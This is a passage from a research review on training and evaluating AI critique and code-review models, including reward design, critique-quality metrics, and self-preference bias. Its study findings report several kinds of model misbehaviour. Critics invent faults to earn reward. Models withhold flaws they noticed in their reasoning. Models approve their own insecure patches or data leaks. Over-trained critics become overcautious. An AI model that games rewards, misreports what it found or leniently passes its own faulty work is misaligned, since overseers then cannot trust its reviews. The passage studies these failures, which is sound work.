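To fix this, Wang and colleagues used a public collection of comparisons in which people had explained their preferences. Another model extracts the main points from the human critique and the trained model's critique, and measures how well they match. The measure is the *F1 score*, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The trained model's reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, with a bonus for a right choice if the model's critique also matches the human one well enough.

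They tested this measure on 49 critiques whose quality they had labelled by hand. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged directly whether each critique was sound, its verdicts matched their labels 73% of the time. When it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92%. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large, and it supports the lesson of CriticGPT's planted bugs that judging a critique is much easier with a known fault to compare it with.

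Adding the bonus improved the trained model's choices on all seven test sets. On data like that used in training, for example, the share of correct choices rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. The model trained with the bonus also used words such as "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable" more often in its critiques, while the one trained without it relied on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful".

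Human critiques are expensive, and most collections of comparisons record only which answer people preferred. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another reward model to predict the bonus where there was no human critique. They had to keep updating it during training because its predictions became less accurate as the critic's style changed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made fuller use of a similar collection of human critiques. They had 12,000 comparisons with a human critique and 48,000 without. From the human critiques, one model learned to write a list of points that a good critique of a given pair of answers should make. A second model learned to mark each point as correctly made, missing or misstated. With *m* points made correctly, *u* missing and *e* misstated, the score is

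2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

Suppose the list has five points and the critic makes three of them correctly. If it omits the other two, it scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it gets them wrong, it scores 6/10 = 0.6, so misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out.

The list also helps when the critic chooses the wrong answer in every attempt at a comparison. All the attempts then earn the same reward, so the critic learns nothing from them. In that case, the critic sees which points it missed or misstated, but not which answer people preferred, and tries again. If it chooses correctly, the new attempt replaces a failed one in the training data.

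After the EnGRICH researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with their full method, 17% of its correct choices came with a flawed critique, compared with 26% when they removed the reward for making the listed points. They also ran their own version of Wang and colleagues' method. Compared with rewarding the choice alone, it did slightly better on one base model and slightly worse on another. Human critiques can help a good deal, but the benefit seems to depend on how the training uses them.

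The formula in EnGRICH also doesn't penalize a critic for inventing faults that aren't on the list, because it counts only the points on the list. The trained critics probably didn't exploit this by padding, since their assessments were no longer than those of most other methods. But a developer who wants to discourage invented faults needs to check the critic's findings directly.

### A second model that checks the findings

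DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, added such a check to the training of a critic for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's problems and then give it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a basically sound one with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If a mathematician gave a proof the score *s* and the critic gave it *s*′, the critic's reward was

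1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that it used the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on the problems the critic lists. For example, a proof might deserve a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that may be zero. A critic that misses this, invents an error in another step and gives the proof 0 still earns full reward. Training would encourage it to invent errors again.

Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the critic's analyses as well, and used these ratings to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*. It checks whether the problems that the critic lists exist and whether they justify the score. The reward became

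format × score accuracy × meta-verifier's rating.

The reward is the product of the three parts, so the critic can't make up for an invented fault by getting the score right. In the example, the meta-verifier's rating should be 0, which would make the reward 0. If the reward were an average of the parts, the critic would still get most of the credit.

With this change, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs remained just as accurate. This suggests the original critic had been giving some correct scores for the wrong reasons. However, the meta-verifier produced the quality ratings, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it. An independent check by mathematicians would be better evidence.

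The meta-verifier also reduced the need for human labels. The critic's scores served as the reward for training an author model, and as the author improved, its proofs contained subtler errors that the critic was more likely to miss. Those proofs were ideal for training the critic, but someone had to score them correctly first. Shao and colleagues automated this. The critic analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a score of 1. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were discarded.

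This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. It relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If the critic misses a proof's fault in every analysis, the proof still goes into the training data labelled as correct.

Training on verdicts can damage a critic's writing as well as its honesty. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes critics that began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves and give abrupt verdicts, though the verdicts were sometimes still correct. It uses a second model to check only for these problems, not the mathematics, so that training doesn't reward them. With this and other changes, training remained stable for more than 300 steps.

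*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a checker to university-level proofs. This checker's task is easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it can compare the critic's analysis with one written by an expert. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Experts read each proof to the end, since a fatal error may follow a harmless slip, and marked which errors were fatal and which were easy to repair.

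Kong and colleagues had chosen difficult proofs for the experts to read, and many were wrong. A critic trained only on these proofs could learn to reject nearly everything. To prevent this, the researchers had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' corrections. Stronger models checked the repaired proofs, and the researchers added about 1,200 that passed to the roughly 2,000 the experts had annotated.

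In use, their critic reads each proof eight times and passes it only if all eight readings approve. If each reading independently had a 50% chance of catching a particular fault and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, a faulty proof would pass only 0.4% of the time, but about a third of sound proofs would fail. Readings by the same model are not independent, so both effects would be weaker in practice. Still, a rule this strict needs a critic that rarely raises false alarms, which is one reason for the repaired proofs.

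The researchers' tests of general-purpose models show that a model can reach the correct verdict without a sound explanation. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but this fell to 55% when it also had to explain its verdict soundly.

### Critics for training and critics for people

OpenAI decided against training one critic for every use. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. They also treat OpenAI's current code reviewer as having a different job from the automated checks that reward its coding model during training.

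One reason is that false alarms take up programmers' time when people read the critiques, but not when a training program uses them. Another is that the two critics have different information. A training task can come with extra details of what the code should do, so the critic can enforce the instructions exactly. A reviewer for people has to deal with incomplete requests and changing conventions, and it will annoy programmers if it is overconfident about what they meant.

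False alarms in training can do harm, however. Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 30% of correct programs, chosen at random, and rightly rejects 95% of faulty ones. Correct programs still pass 70% of the time and faulty ones 5%, so the coding model learns to write correct programs. But if the false alarms all fall on correct programs with few safety checks, the model will learn to fill its code with unnecessary checks. Trębacz and colleagues worry about a similar effect, in which a model trained too heavily to satisfy its critic may become overcautious or adopt a stilted style. At OpenAI the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so these habits could also make its reviews worse.

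That arrangement also risks teaching the model to write code that gets past its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in model-written and human-written code, and so far they consider it similarly effective on both. Neither count would include a fault that the model tends to overlook both when writing code and when reviewing it.

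## How the quality of a critique is measured

A critique is harder to score than the answer to a sum because there is usually no complete list of the work's faults to compare it with. When a critic reports an unexpected fault, it may be a real fault that had been missed or a false alarm.

A finding can also be partly right. Suppose a critic reports that `longest_run`, the function that ignores the last run in a string, returns 1 instead of 3 for `"abbb"` because its loop starts at the second character. The function does return 1, but the critic is wrong about the cause. The loop has to start at the second character because it compares each character with the one before. A scorer who checks only whether the critic noticed the bug will give it credit, even though a programmer who believed the explanation would change the wrong line.

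Researchers measure the quality of a critique in four main ways. They plant errors in the work and count how many the critic finds, compare its findings with a reference critique, check whether the work improves after revision, or observe what authors do with the findings. A critic can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Recovering planted errors

When an error is planted in a piece of work, the scorer knows of at least one fault that a critique should find. OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, and two years earlier Saunders and colleagues had used a similar method to test whether critiques help people find flaws. They asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries, each with an intended flaw. Labelers found the intended flaws about 50% more often when they could read a model's critiques.

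This measure rewards recall, so a critic can do well on it by listing everything that might be wrong. Researchers therefore also need to count false alarms, but planted errors are less useful for measuring those. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 30 pieces of work in which a model had planted 150 errors. It credits each planted error once and counts every other finding as a false positive, even if the finding correctly describes a fault that was there before the errors were planted. A critic that found four planted errors and two older faults would therefore have a measured precision of 4/6, although all six findings were right.

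The score also depends on which errors the researchers plant. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest planted flaw for every model to detect, and a model that noticed an omission once could miss it on another attempt. Prompts aimed at omissions caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A critic of any skill will therefore score better on a test with few omissions. Planted errors can also differ from errors that occur naturally, as they did in the CriticGPT study.

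### Matching findings to a reference critique

Researchers can instead have experts list the faults in ordinary work, then match the critic's findings against that list one by one. Suppose the experts list four faults in a report. A critic makes five findings, and three of them match. Then

precision = 3/5 = 0.60,  recall = 3/4 = 0.75,

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

A critic scores well on this measure by covering the reference list and adding little to it, which is a problem when the list is incomplete. Suppose one of the two unmatched findings is a misquoted date that the experts overlooked, and the other is a false alarm. The critic then found four of the report's five faults, so its true precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. But the scorer counts the misquoted date as a false alarm because it isn't on the list.

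The missing fault can even reverse the ranking of two critics. The table also includes a more cautious critic that reports only the three matching faults.

| | Precision, recall, F1 against the reference | Precision, recall, F1 against all five faults |
|---|---|---|
| Critic with five findings | 0.60, 0.75, 0.67 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Cautious critic with three findings | 1.00, 0.75, 0.86 | 1.00, 0.60, 0.75 |

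Real reference lists omit some faults and include some issues that are not faults. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) examines a list of 136 issues in 50 code changes, along with the comments of 20 reviewing tools. It looks for concerns that at least three independent families of tools raised but the list omits. These may be real faults, though the tools may also share a mistake. All 20 tools missed the same six listed issues, and at least three other listed issues were wrong or debatable. One of these treated the use of a Python 3.13 feature as a fault, although the project was meant to use that version. A tool that correctly did not flag this would have lower recall.

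It is hard to find out afterwards which unmatched findings were real. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a reviewer that objected to 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their hidden tests. A model extracted the inputs mentioned in each objection, and the researchers ran the program and a reference solution on them. The outputs differed for 2 objections and matched for 9, and the other 9 had no valid input to try. The researchers declined to classify any of the 20 as a true positive or a false alarm, because a program can differ from the reference solution and still meet its requirements, and an objection can be right even if the outputs match on one input.

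One response is to report no precision. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives only the share of reference faults that each reviewer found, because an unmatched comment may still be valid. This avoids penalising valid findings missing from the reference list, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms each reviewer raised. The EnGRICH formula of Li and colleagues has the same drawback. The critic with five findings would score 6/7 = 0.86 if it omitted the fourth listed fault, and ten more false alarms wouldn't change that score.

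*The Critique of Critique* (2024) splits each critique into single statements. A model checks whether each statement is true, and the reference is used only to measure recall. If each finding is one statement, the critic with five findings now has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.77. But the model has to recognise true statements without a reference, which is much of the original problem. A critic could also raise its precision by making true remarks that identify no fault, such as stating the number of pages in the report.

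*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) points out that two experienced reviewers may make equally valid comments on the same change in quite different words. A benchmark that compares wording with a single reference will therefore underrate some good critiques. Having a model compare the meaning helps, as in the training method of Wang and colleagues. In their small test, recall of all the points in the human critique agreed best with their own labels, at 94%. They still used F1 on the main points for training, partly because models tended to exploit recall when it was the reward.

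*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used references for grading rather than for counting matches. GPT-4 marked each critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human-checked reference, which was worth 8. Its marks agreed closely with human judgements, but much less closely when it had no reference. The benchmark covers nine kinds of task, including translation, conversation, mathematics and programming. It tests whether a model can criticise one answer, compare two answers, correct an answer, and judge another model's critique, so its overall score combines critique with revision and scoring.

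In CriticEval's results, which are now dated, GPT-4-turbo scored 7.84 for critiques of single answers and the smallest Llama 2 model scored 3.44. The ranking may have favoured GPT-4-turbo, because it had drafted the reference critiques and GPT-4 was the judge. A more lasting finding is that good answers were harder to critique well than bad ones. A critic's score on weak answers may therefore overstate how useful the critic will be to a model that writes good answers.

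### Improvement in the revised work

One way to score a critique is to check the correction it leads to instead of judging its text. *RealCritic*, a benchmark from January 2025, does this with eight sets of reasoning problems. The critic reads a problem and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. It gets credit if the corrected answer is right.

RealCritic scores a model's critiques of its own solutions separately from its critiques of other models' solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did better than the ordinary models in both settings, although the ordinary models were about as good at solving the problems directly. Some ordinary models did worse when they critiqued their own solutions than when they just answered the problems. All of these models are obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models critique.

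The work can improve despite a poor critique, though, as it did in Anthropic's revision experiment. A strong model can solve the problem again from scratch. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) similarly describes models' revisions of their own answers as new answers written with the old one in view. RealCritic includes a check against solving the problem afresh. When the critic and the author are separate models, a control group can measure the effect.

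For the control, the researchers give the same author model the same drafts but replace each critique with a bare message such as "incorrect, try again". The author still gets the critic's verdict and a second attempt, but no findings. If it repairs 60 of 100 wrong answers after the bare message and 66 after the full critiques, the content of the critiques accounts for only six repairs. A score without the control would credit the critic with all 66. The researchers should also use the bare message for any right answers that the critic rejected, because otherwise the control would leave out the harm done by wrong verdicts.

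*CriticGEC* (2026) includes this control in a test on correcting Chinese grammar. The researchers scored the author model's corrections with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. On one test set, the score was 19.03 with no critic and 46.44 with full critiques from a specially trained critic. With only the verdict, the author model found slightly more errors but made many more wrong changes. Results with an untrained critic were worse than with no critic. The content of the critiques clearly mattered here, but this control can't show whether a critic explains a fault or simply supplies the corrected sentence.

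Saunders and colleagues compared revisions made with a critique to revisions made without one. Critiques helped only when the researchers generated several and used the one the model rated most helpful. Even then, using the same computation to generate several revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked better.

A revision score also depends on which model does the revising. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Kim et al., 2026), different models revised identical drafts, and their success rates differed by 45 to 77 percentage points on the drafts that needed revision. Two critics' revision scores are therefore comparable only if the same model revises the same drafts.

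### A test with the author held fixed

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) meets that condition and gives more recent figures for the distinction that RealCritic drew. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Different critics then reviewed the same solutions, and Flash-Lite revised each rejected solution once.

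| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The critic with the highest recall was the same model as the author, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers. Final accuracy mostly hides these errors because the author kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases. In the other three, it changed a right answer to a wrong one. The author also repaired 9 wrong answers, so final accuracy was 52 + 9 − 3 = 58%. If it had switched to a wrong answer in all 18 cases, final accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%.

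Only the improvement from 52% to 64% was statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that gpt-oss-20b was the better critic overall. The critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. And 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which may have lowered both of its rejection rates.

Separating a model's own work from other models' work also matters when critics judge individual steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests this on reasoning about sound recordings. Two small models were better at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, but most of the stronger critics were worse at judging their own. An average over all the reasoning would hide this difference.

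### Damaging good critiques on purpose

Another way to learn what makes a critique useful is to degrade good critiques and measure how much less useful they become. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with critiques of video captions in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. A model drafted a detailed caption for a clip, a trained annotator wrote a critique, and the model revised the caption. The annotator kept changing the critique until the revised caption was accurate.

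The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage these critiques in one respect at a time:

- To make a critique inaccurate, it replaced a correct point with a false one, such as changing "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is wearing blue, not white". If the draft had no faults, it invented one.
- To make a critique incomplete, it removed a necessary correction.
- To make a critique unconstructive, it removed the remedy, leaving only "the man is not wearing white".

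Researchers trained a small video model with each version of the critiques and tested it on three tasks. Captions and critiques were scored by how many short word sequences they shared with a reference text. When the model chose between a draft caption and its corrected version, the score was the percentage of correct choices, where chance is 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Captions | Choices | Critiques |
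|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, after a second human check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Without remedies | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

All three kinds of damage lowered every score, and inaccuracy lowered them most. The same model trained only on captions scored 12.0 on captioning, so the inaccurate critiques seem to have contributed almost nothing to that task. These results are good evidence that accuracy, completeness and a remedy each make critiques more useful for training. They don't show how much each would matter in a single revision, because Cen and colleagues measured the trained models, not captions revised with the damaged critiques.

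The order of the three is also uncertain, because inventing a colour and deleting a correction may not be equally harmful. Deleting the correction may matter less to other users. An editor told that a conclusion is false can often work out what to write instead, whereas a model learning to describe clothes needs to be told that the shirt was black.

### What authors do with the findings

Once a critic is in use, developers can count how often authors act on its findings, as OpenAI did with its code reviewer. This needs no reference list and rewards findings that authors think are worth acting on, but it can favour easy findings over important ones. For example, a critic that makes ten comments about spelling, nine of which the author accepts, scores 90%, while a critic that makes four comments about serious bugs, two of which the author fixes, scores 50%.

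Authors' stated intentions are a poor guide to whether they will act on a critique. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) examined a tool that commented on peer reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers often said they intended to revise but followed through inconsistently. Those who did revise mostly added detail or made their reviews clearer, and those who didn't often complained that the feedback was too generic. Simply counting revised reviews would give a clearer sentence the same weight as a corrected misjudgement.

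An author can also ignore a correct critique. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by counting changes only after critiques that a separate check had confirmed as useful. It compared two ways of organising copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a pipeline, a planner divided up the problem, an author solved it, and a critic reviewed the answer. In the other, a group discussion, three copies shared one answer and all had to approve it.

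| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repair following critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's critic was more precise, but its correct warnings usually had no effect on the next answer. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in their final results to ignored critiques alone. When Yang and colleagues required the pipeline's author to acknowledge each critique, final accuracy fell, so acknowledgement isn't a reliable measure of whether an author has used a critique.

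### Faults that a model detects but doesn't explain

All four measures depend on what the critic writes, but a model may detect that work is faulty without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap in 2022 using models of five sizes, which they trained to write summaries on a given topic, classify whether a summary contained a flaw, and write critiques.

For each question, a model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. To measure detection, they kept the summary that the model scored as less likely to be flawed. To measure explanation, they had the model critique both summaries, asked people which critiques were valid and how severe the faults were, and kept the summary with the less severe fault. People then rated the summaries that each method kept. If detection picked better summaries than explanation did, the model must have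 had some information about quality that its critiques left out.

For example, if detection picked the better summary in 70 of 100 pairs and explanation did so in 62, the gap would be 8 percentage points. Saunders and colleagues found that detection was ahead on summaries, and that the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. Detection was also ahead on a logic puzzle, but explanation was ahead on addition and a reading test. They concluded that the gap depends on the task.

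The explanation method had an advantage because people discarded invalid critiques, so the model could guess at faults without penalty. But some of what the model detected may not have been explainable as a fault. For instance, it might have predicted a poor summary from the writing style of a careless labeler. The human ratings were also imperfect because people missed flaws in the summaries.

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which allows a more direct measurement. In their tests with flawed picture questions, Li and colleagues compared the reasoning of five models with their final answers. On average, 46% of the flaws identified in the reasoning were missing from the answer. The models were about equally good at noticing flaws while reasoning, but differed much more in how often they told the user. *RPCBench* (2026) reports that, when seven models were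 asked for recommendations based on a false assumption, their answers left out the problem in 27% of the cases where the reasoning had identified it.

These models had already described the fault, so their failure was in reporting it rather than explaining it. Neither test asked them to look for faults, and explicitly requesting a critique might recover many of the missing ones, though perhaps not all. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from mistakes inserted into their reasoning and reached the right answer without ever mentioning the mistakes. Comparing reasoning with answers would miss those cases.

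For models that do look for faults, the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 did worse on invalid proofs when Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation, but some of its poorly explained rejections may have been right by luck. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found little sign of a gap between detecting faults and explaining them when people marked four models' explanations of security faults. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations received full marks in 93.6% of the evaluations, and the models that explained faults badly were mostly also worse at detecting them.

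## When a model reviews its own work

Suppose a model writes `longest_run`, the function that ignores the last run in a string. A programmer then asks the same model to review the function, and the model approves it. The approval has three quite different possible explanations.

The model may lack the knowledge to see the fault. If it doesn't think of a string that ends in its longest run, it will miss this bug whoever wrote the function. It may instead show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from others, perhaps because the style is familiar. Or it may show *self-attribution bias*, a tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, as it does here by showing the function as the model's earlier message.

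The mistake is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Pasting the function into a new conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but it doesn't add any knowledge the model lacked, and the function is still in the model's own style.

### Preference or missing knowledge?

Researchers usually look for self-preference by having several models judge one another's work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with objective criteria that software can check. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, and divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

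On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that makes very few mistakes about other models' work can have a high ratio even if it makes only a modest number of mistakes about its own.

A high ratio may also reflect missing knowledge. If GPT-5 fails a problem because it misreads the task, it may misread the task again as a judge and pass its own faulty program. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference persists when they control for difficulty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for missing knowledge directly. They asked a judge to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's better one, then repeated the comparison with a third model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the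 judge's. If the judge picks the wrong answer just as often the second time, it does so because it can't tell which answer is better, rather than because it favours its own.

On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, and other models' wrong answers almost exactly as often. The larger Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23 percentage points more than it favoured other models'. Over all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after controlling for how often the judges favoured other models' wrong answers. That share could well be higher today, because the judges were older models and the remaining preference tended to be stronger in the larger ones.

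*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and removing the grading criteria didn't weaken the effect. But a model that has learned a wrong dose will write it in its answer and then approve it, so this method can't fully separate a preference for its own answers from missing knowledge.

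### The same action in two places

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the work fixed and change only where it appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate actions such as a proposed change to a program (a *patch*) or an email. They used three formats:

- in the *baseline*, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation;
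- in the *previous-turn* format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating;
- in the *same-turn* format, the model produced the action and rated it within a single reply.

In one study, researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four main datasets. The first consisted of real software problems, with tests to show whether a patch worked. In the second, the researchers had added code comments that tempted the model to write an insecure patch. The third contained 200 fixed scenarios about using a computer, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, a model handling a company's email could leak confidential documents.

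For the software problems, the researchers used *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation (the baseline format), the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was the model's own earlier message (the previous-turn format) and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply (the same-turn format). This means that the model misordered about 1, 8 and 11 in 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch, respectively. The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones; an equal rise in all ratings would not have changed the order.

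The insecure patches gave the most striking result. The added comments looked like notes from the program's maintainers and encouraged practices such as building database queries unsafely. Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked models whether to approve them. Every patch contained a security fault, so any approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

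Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch usually did not make it much more lenient. In new conversations, they described the same insecure patch as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. A model's average ratings under these descriptions were typically within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when a patch that the model really had written appeared as its earlier message.

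*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Because the ingredients were already written, the sets carried no trace of a model's prose style. Sets averaged about 4.9 when labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had actually chosen them. All ten models gave higher scores under the first label.

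The two results are closer than they sound. A difference of 0.4 on a 7-point scale is proportionally similar to half a point on a 10-point scale. Chae's judges were also rating something with no correct answer, where a label probably has more influence than it would on ratings of a security fault. Labels don't always shift ratings in the same direction, either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, showing judges which model had written each medical answer slightly reduced their self-preference.

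In the coding tests, position alone also had little effect. When models rated patches that another model had written, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the patch appeared as the rater's own earlier message. The bias occurred only when a model rated its own patch and that patch appeared as its own earlier message. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers, but don't know how the models do this.

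This comparison has a weakness, because the figures appear to come from different raters. The 0.99 seems to come from Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches, and the lower figures from GPT-5 rating its own. A broader test, in which many models rated their own and one another's patches, is better evidence. In that test too, inflated ratings occurred mainly where a model rated its own work.

The result matters for anyone who tests a critic before using it. Suppose a developer collects a hundred old patches, inserts each one as the critic's own earlier message, and finds that hardly any failing patch scores above 7. If the developer then lets the model approve its own patches whenever it rates them above 7, more failing patches get through than in the test, because the model rates its own failing patches higher than the ones in the test. To detect this, the developer has to test the critic on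 work it has just produced.

Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. Models underestimated the risk of some actions in the 200 prepared scenarios, which they had not chosen themselves. But seven of the ten models judged prepared essays on ethical questions more harshly, on average, when the essays were presented as their own. The experiments were short and simple, so they don't show how strong the bias is after a coding agent has worked for hours.

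### Self-correction without outside information

Research on whether models can correct themselves began by asking a model to review its answer and then answer again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside information, such as test results or another model's critique.

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-review, but some had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With the answer key, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the score fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, probably because the request for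 review led it to choose another plausible option.

Another reported gain came from a review request that described the task more fully than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the original request, the first answers scored 81.8 and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1. They concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

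Was that ability missing, or did the models have it and fail to use it? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. When a user's message contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would explain that the answer is 2. When the same claim opened the model's own reply, it might simply stop there. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

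1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when the same error is in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

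Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui traces the failure to training data. Example answers written by people rarely include a mistake followed by a correction, while the worked reasoning used to train reasoning models contains many. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training a small model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%.

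These errors were inserted, but Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They might have caught more if the message had asked for a review, but they probably lacked the knowledge to see many of the remaining errors.

Reasoning training nearly eliminates Tsui's blind spot, but extra reasoning did not help in the experiments of Khullar and colleagues. The two tests measure different things, since Tsui's model is still working and can change direction, while Khullar's has to rate work it has finished.

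Newer models often check their work without being asked. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, and in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. But *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning models reconsider their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Explicitly asking a model to review its answer can still help, depending on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models. One task was a true-or-false puzzle in which every clause of a formula must hold, so a wrong answer is easy to spot. On this task, reviewing raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

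On expert-level exam questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 percentage points. The 2023 finding that reviewing lowers accuracy is therefore no longer true in general, but Huang's explanation still fits these results, since self-correction works well when the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

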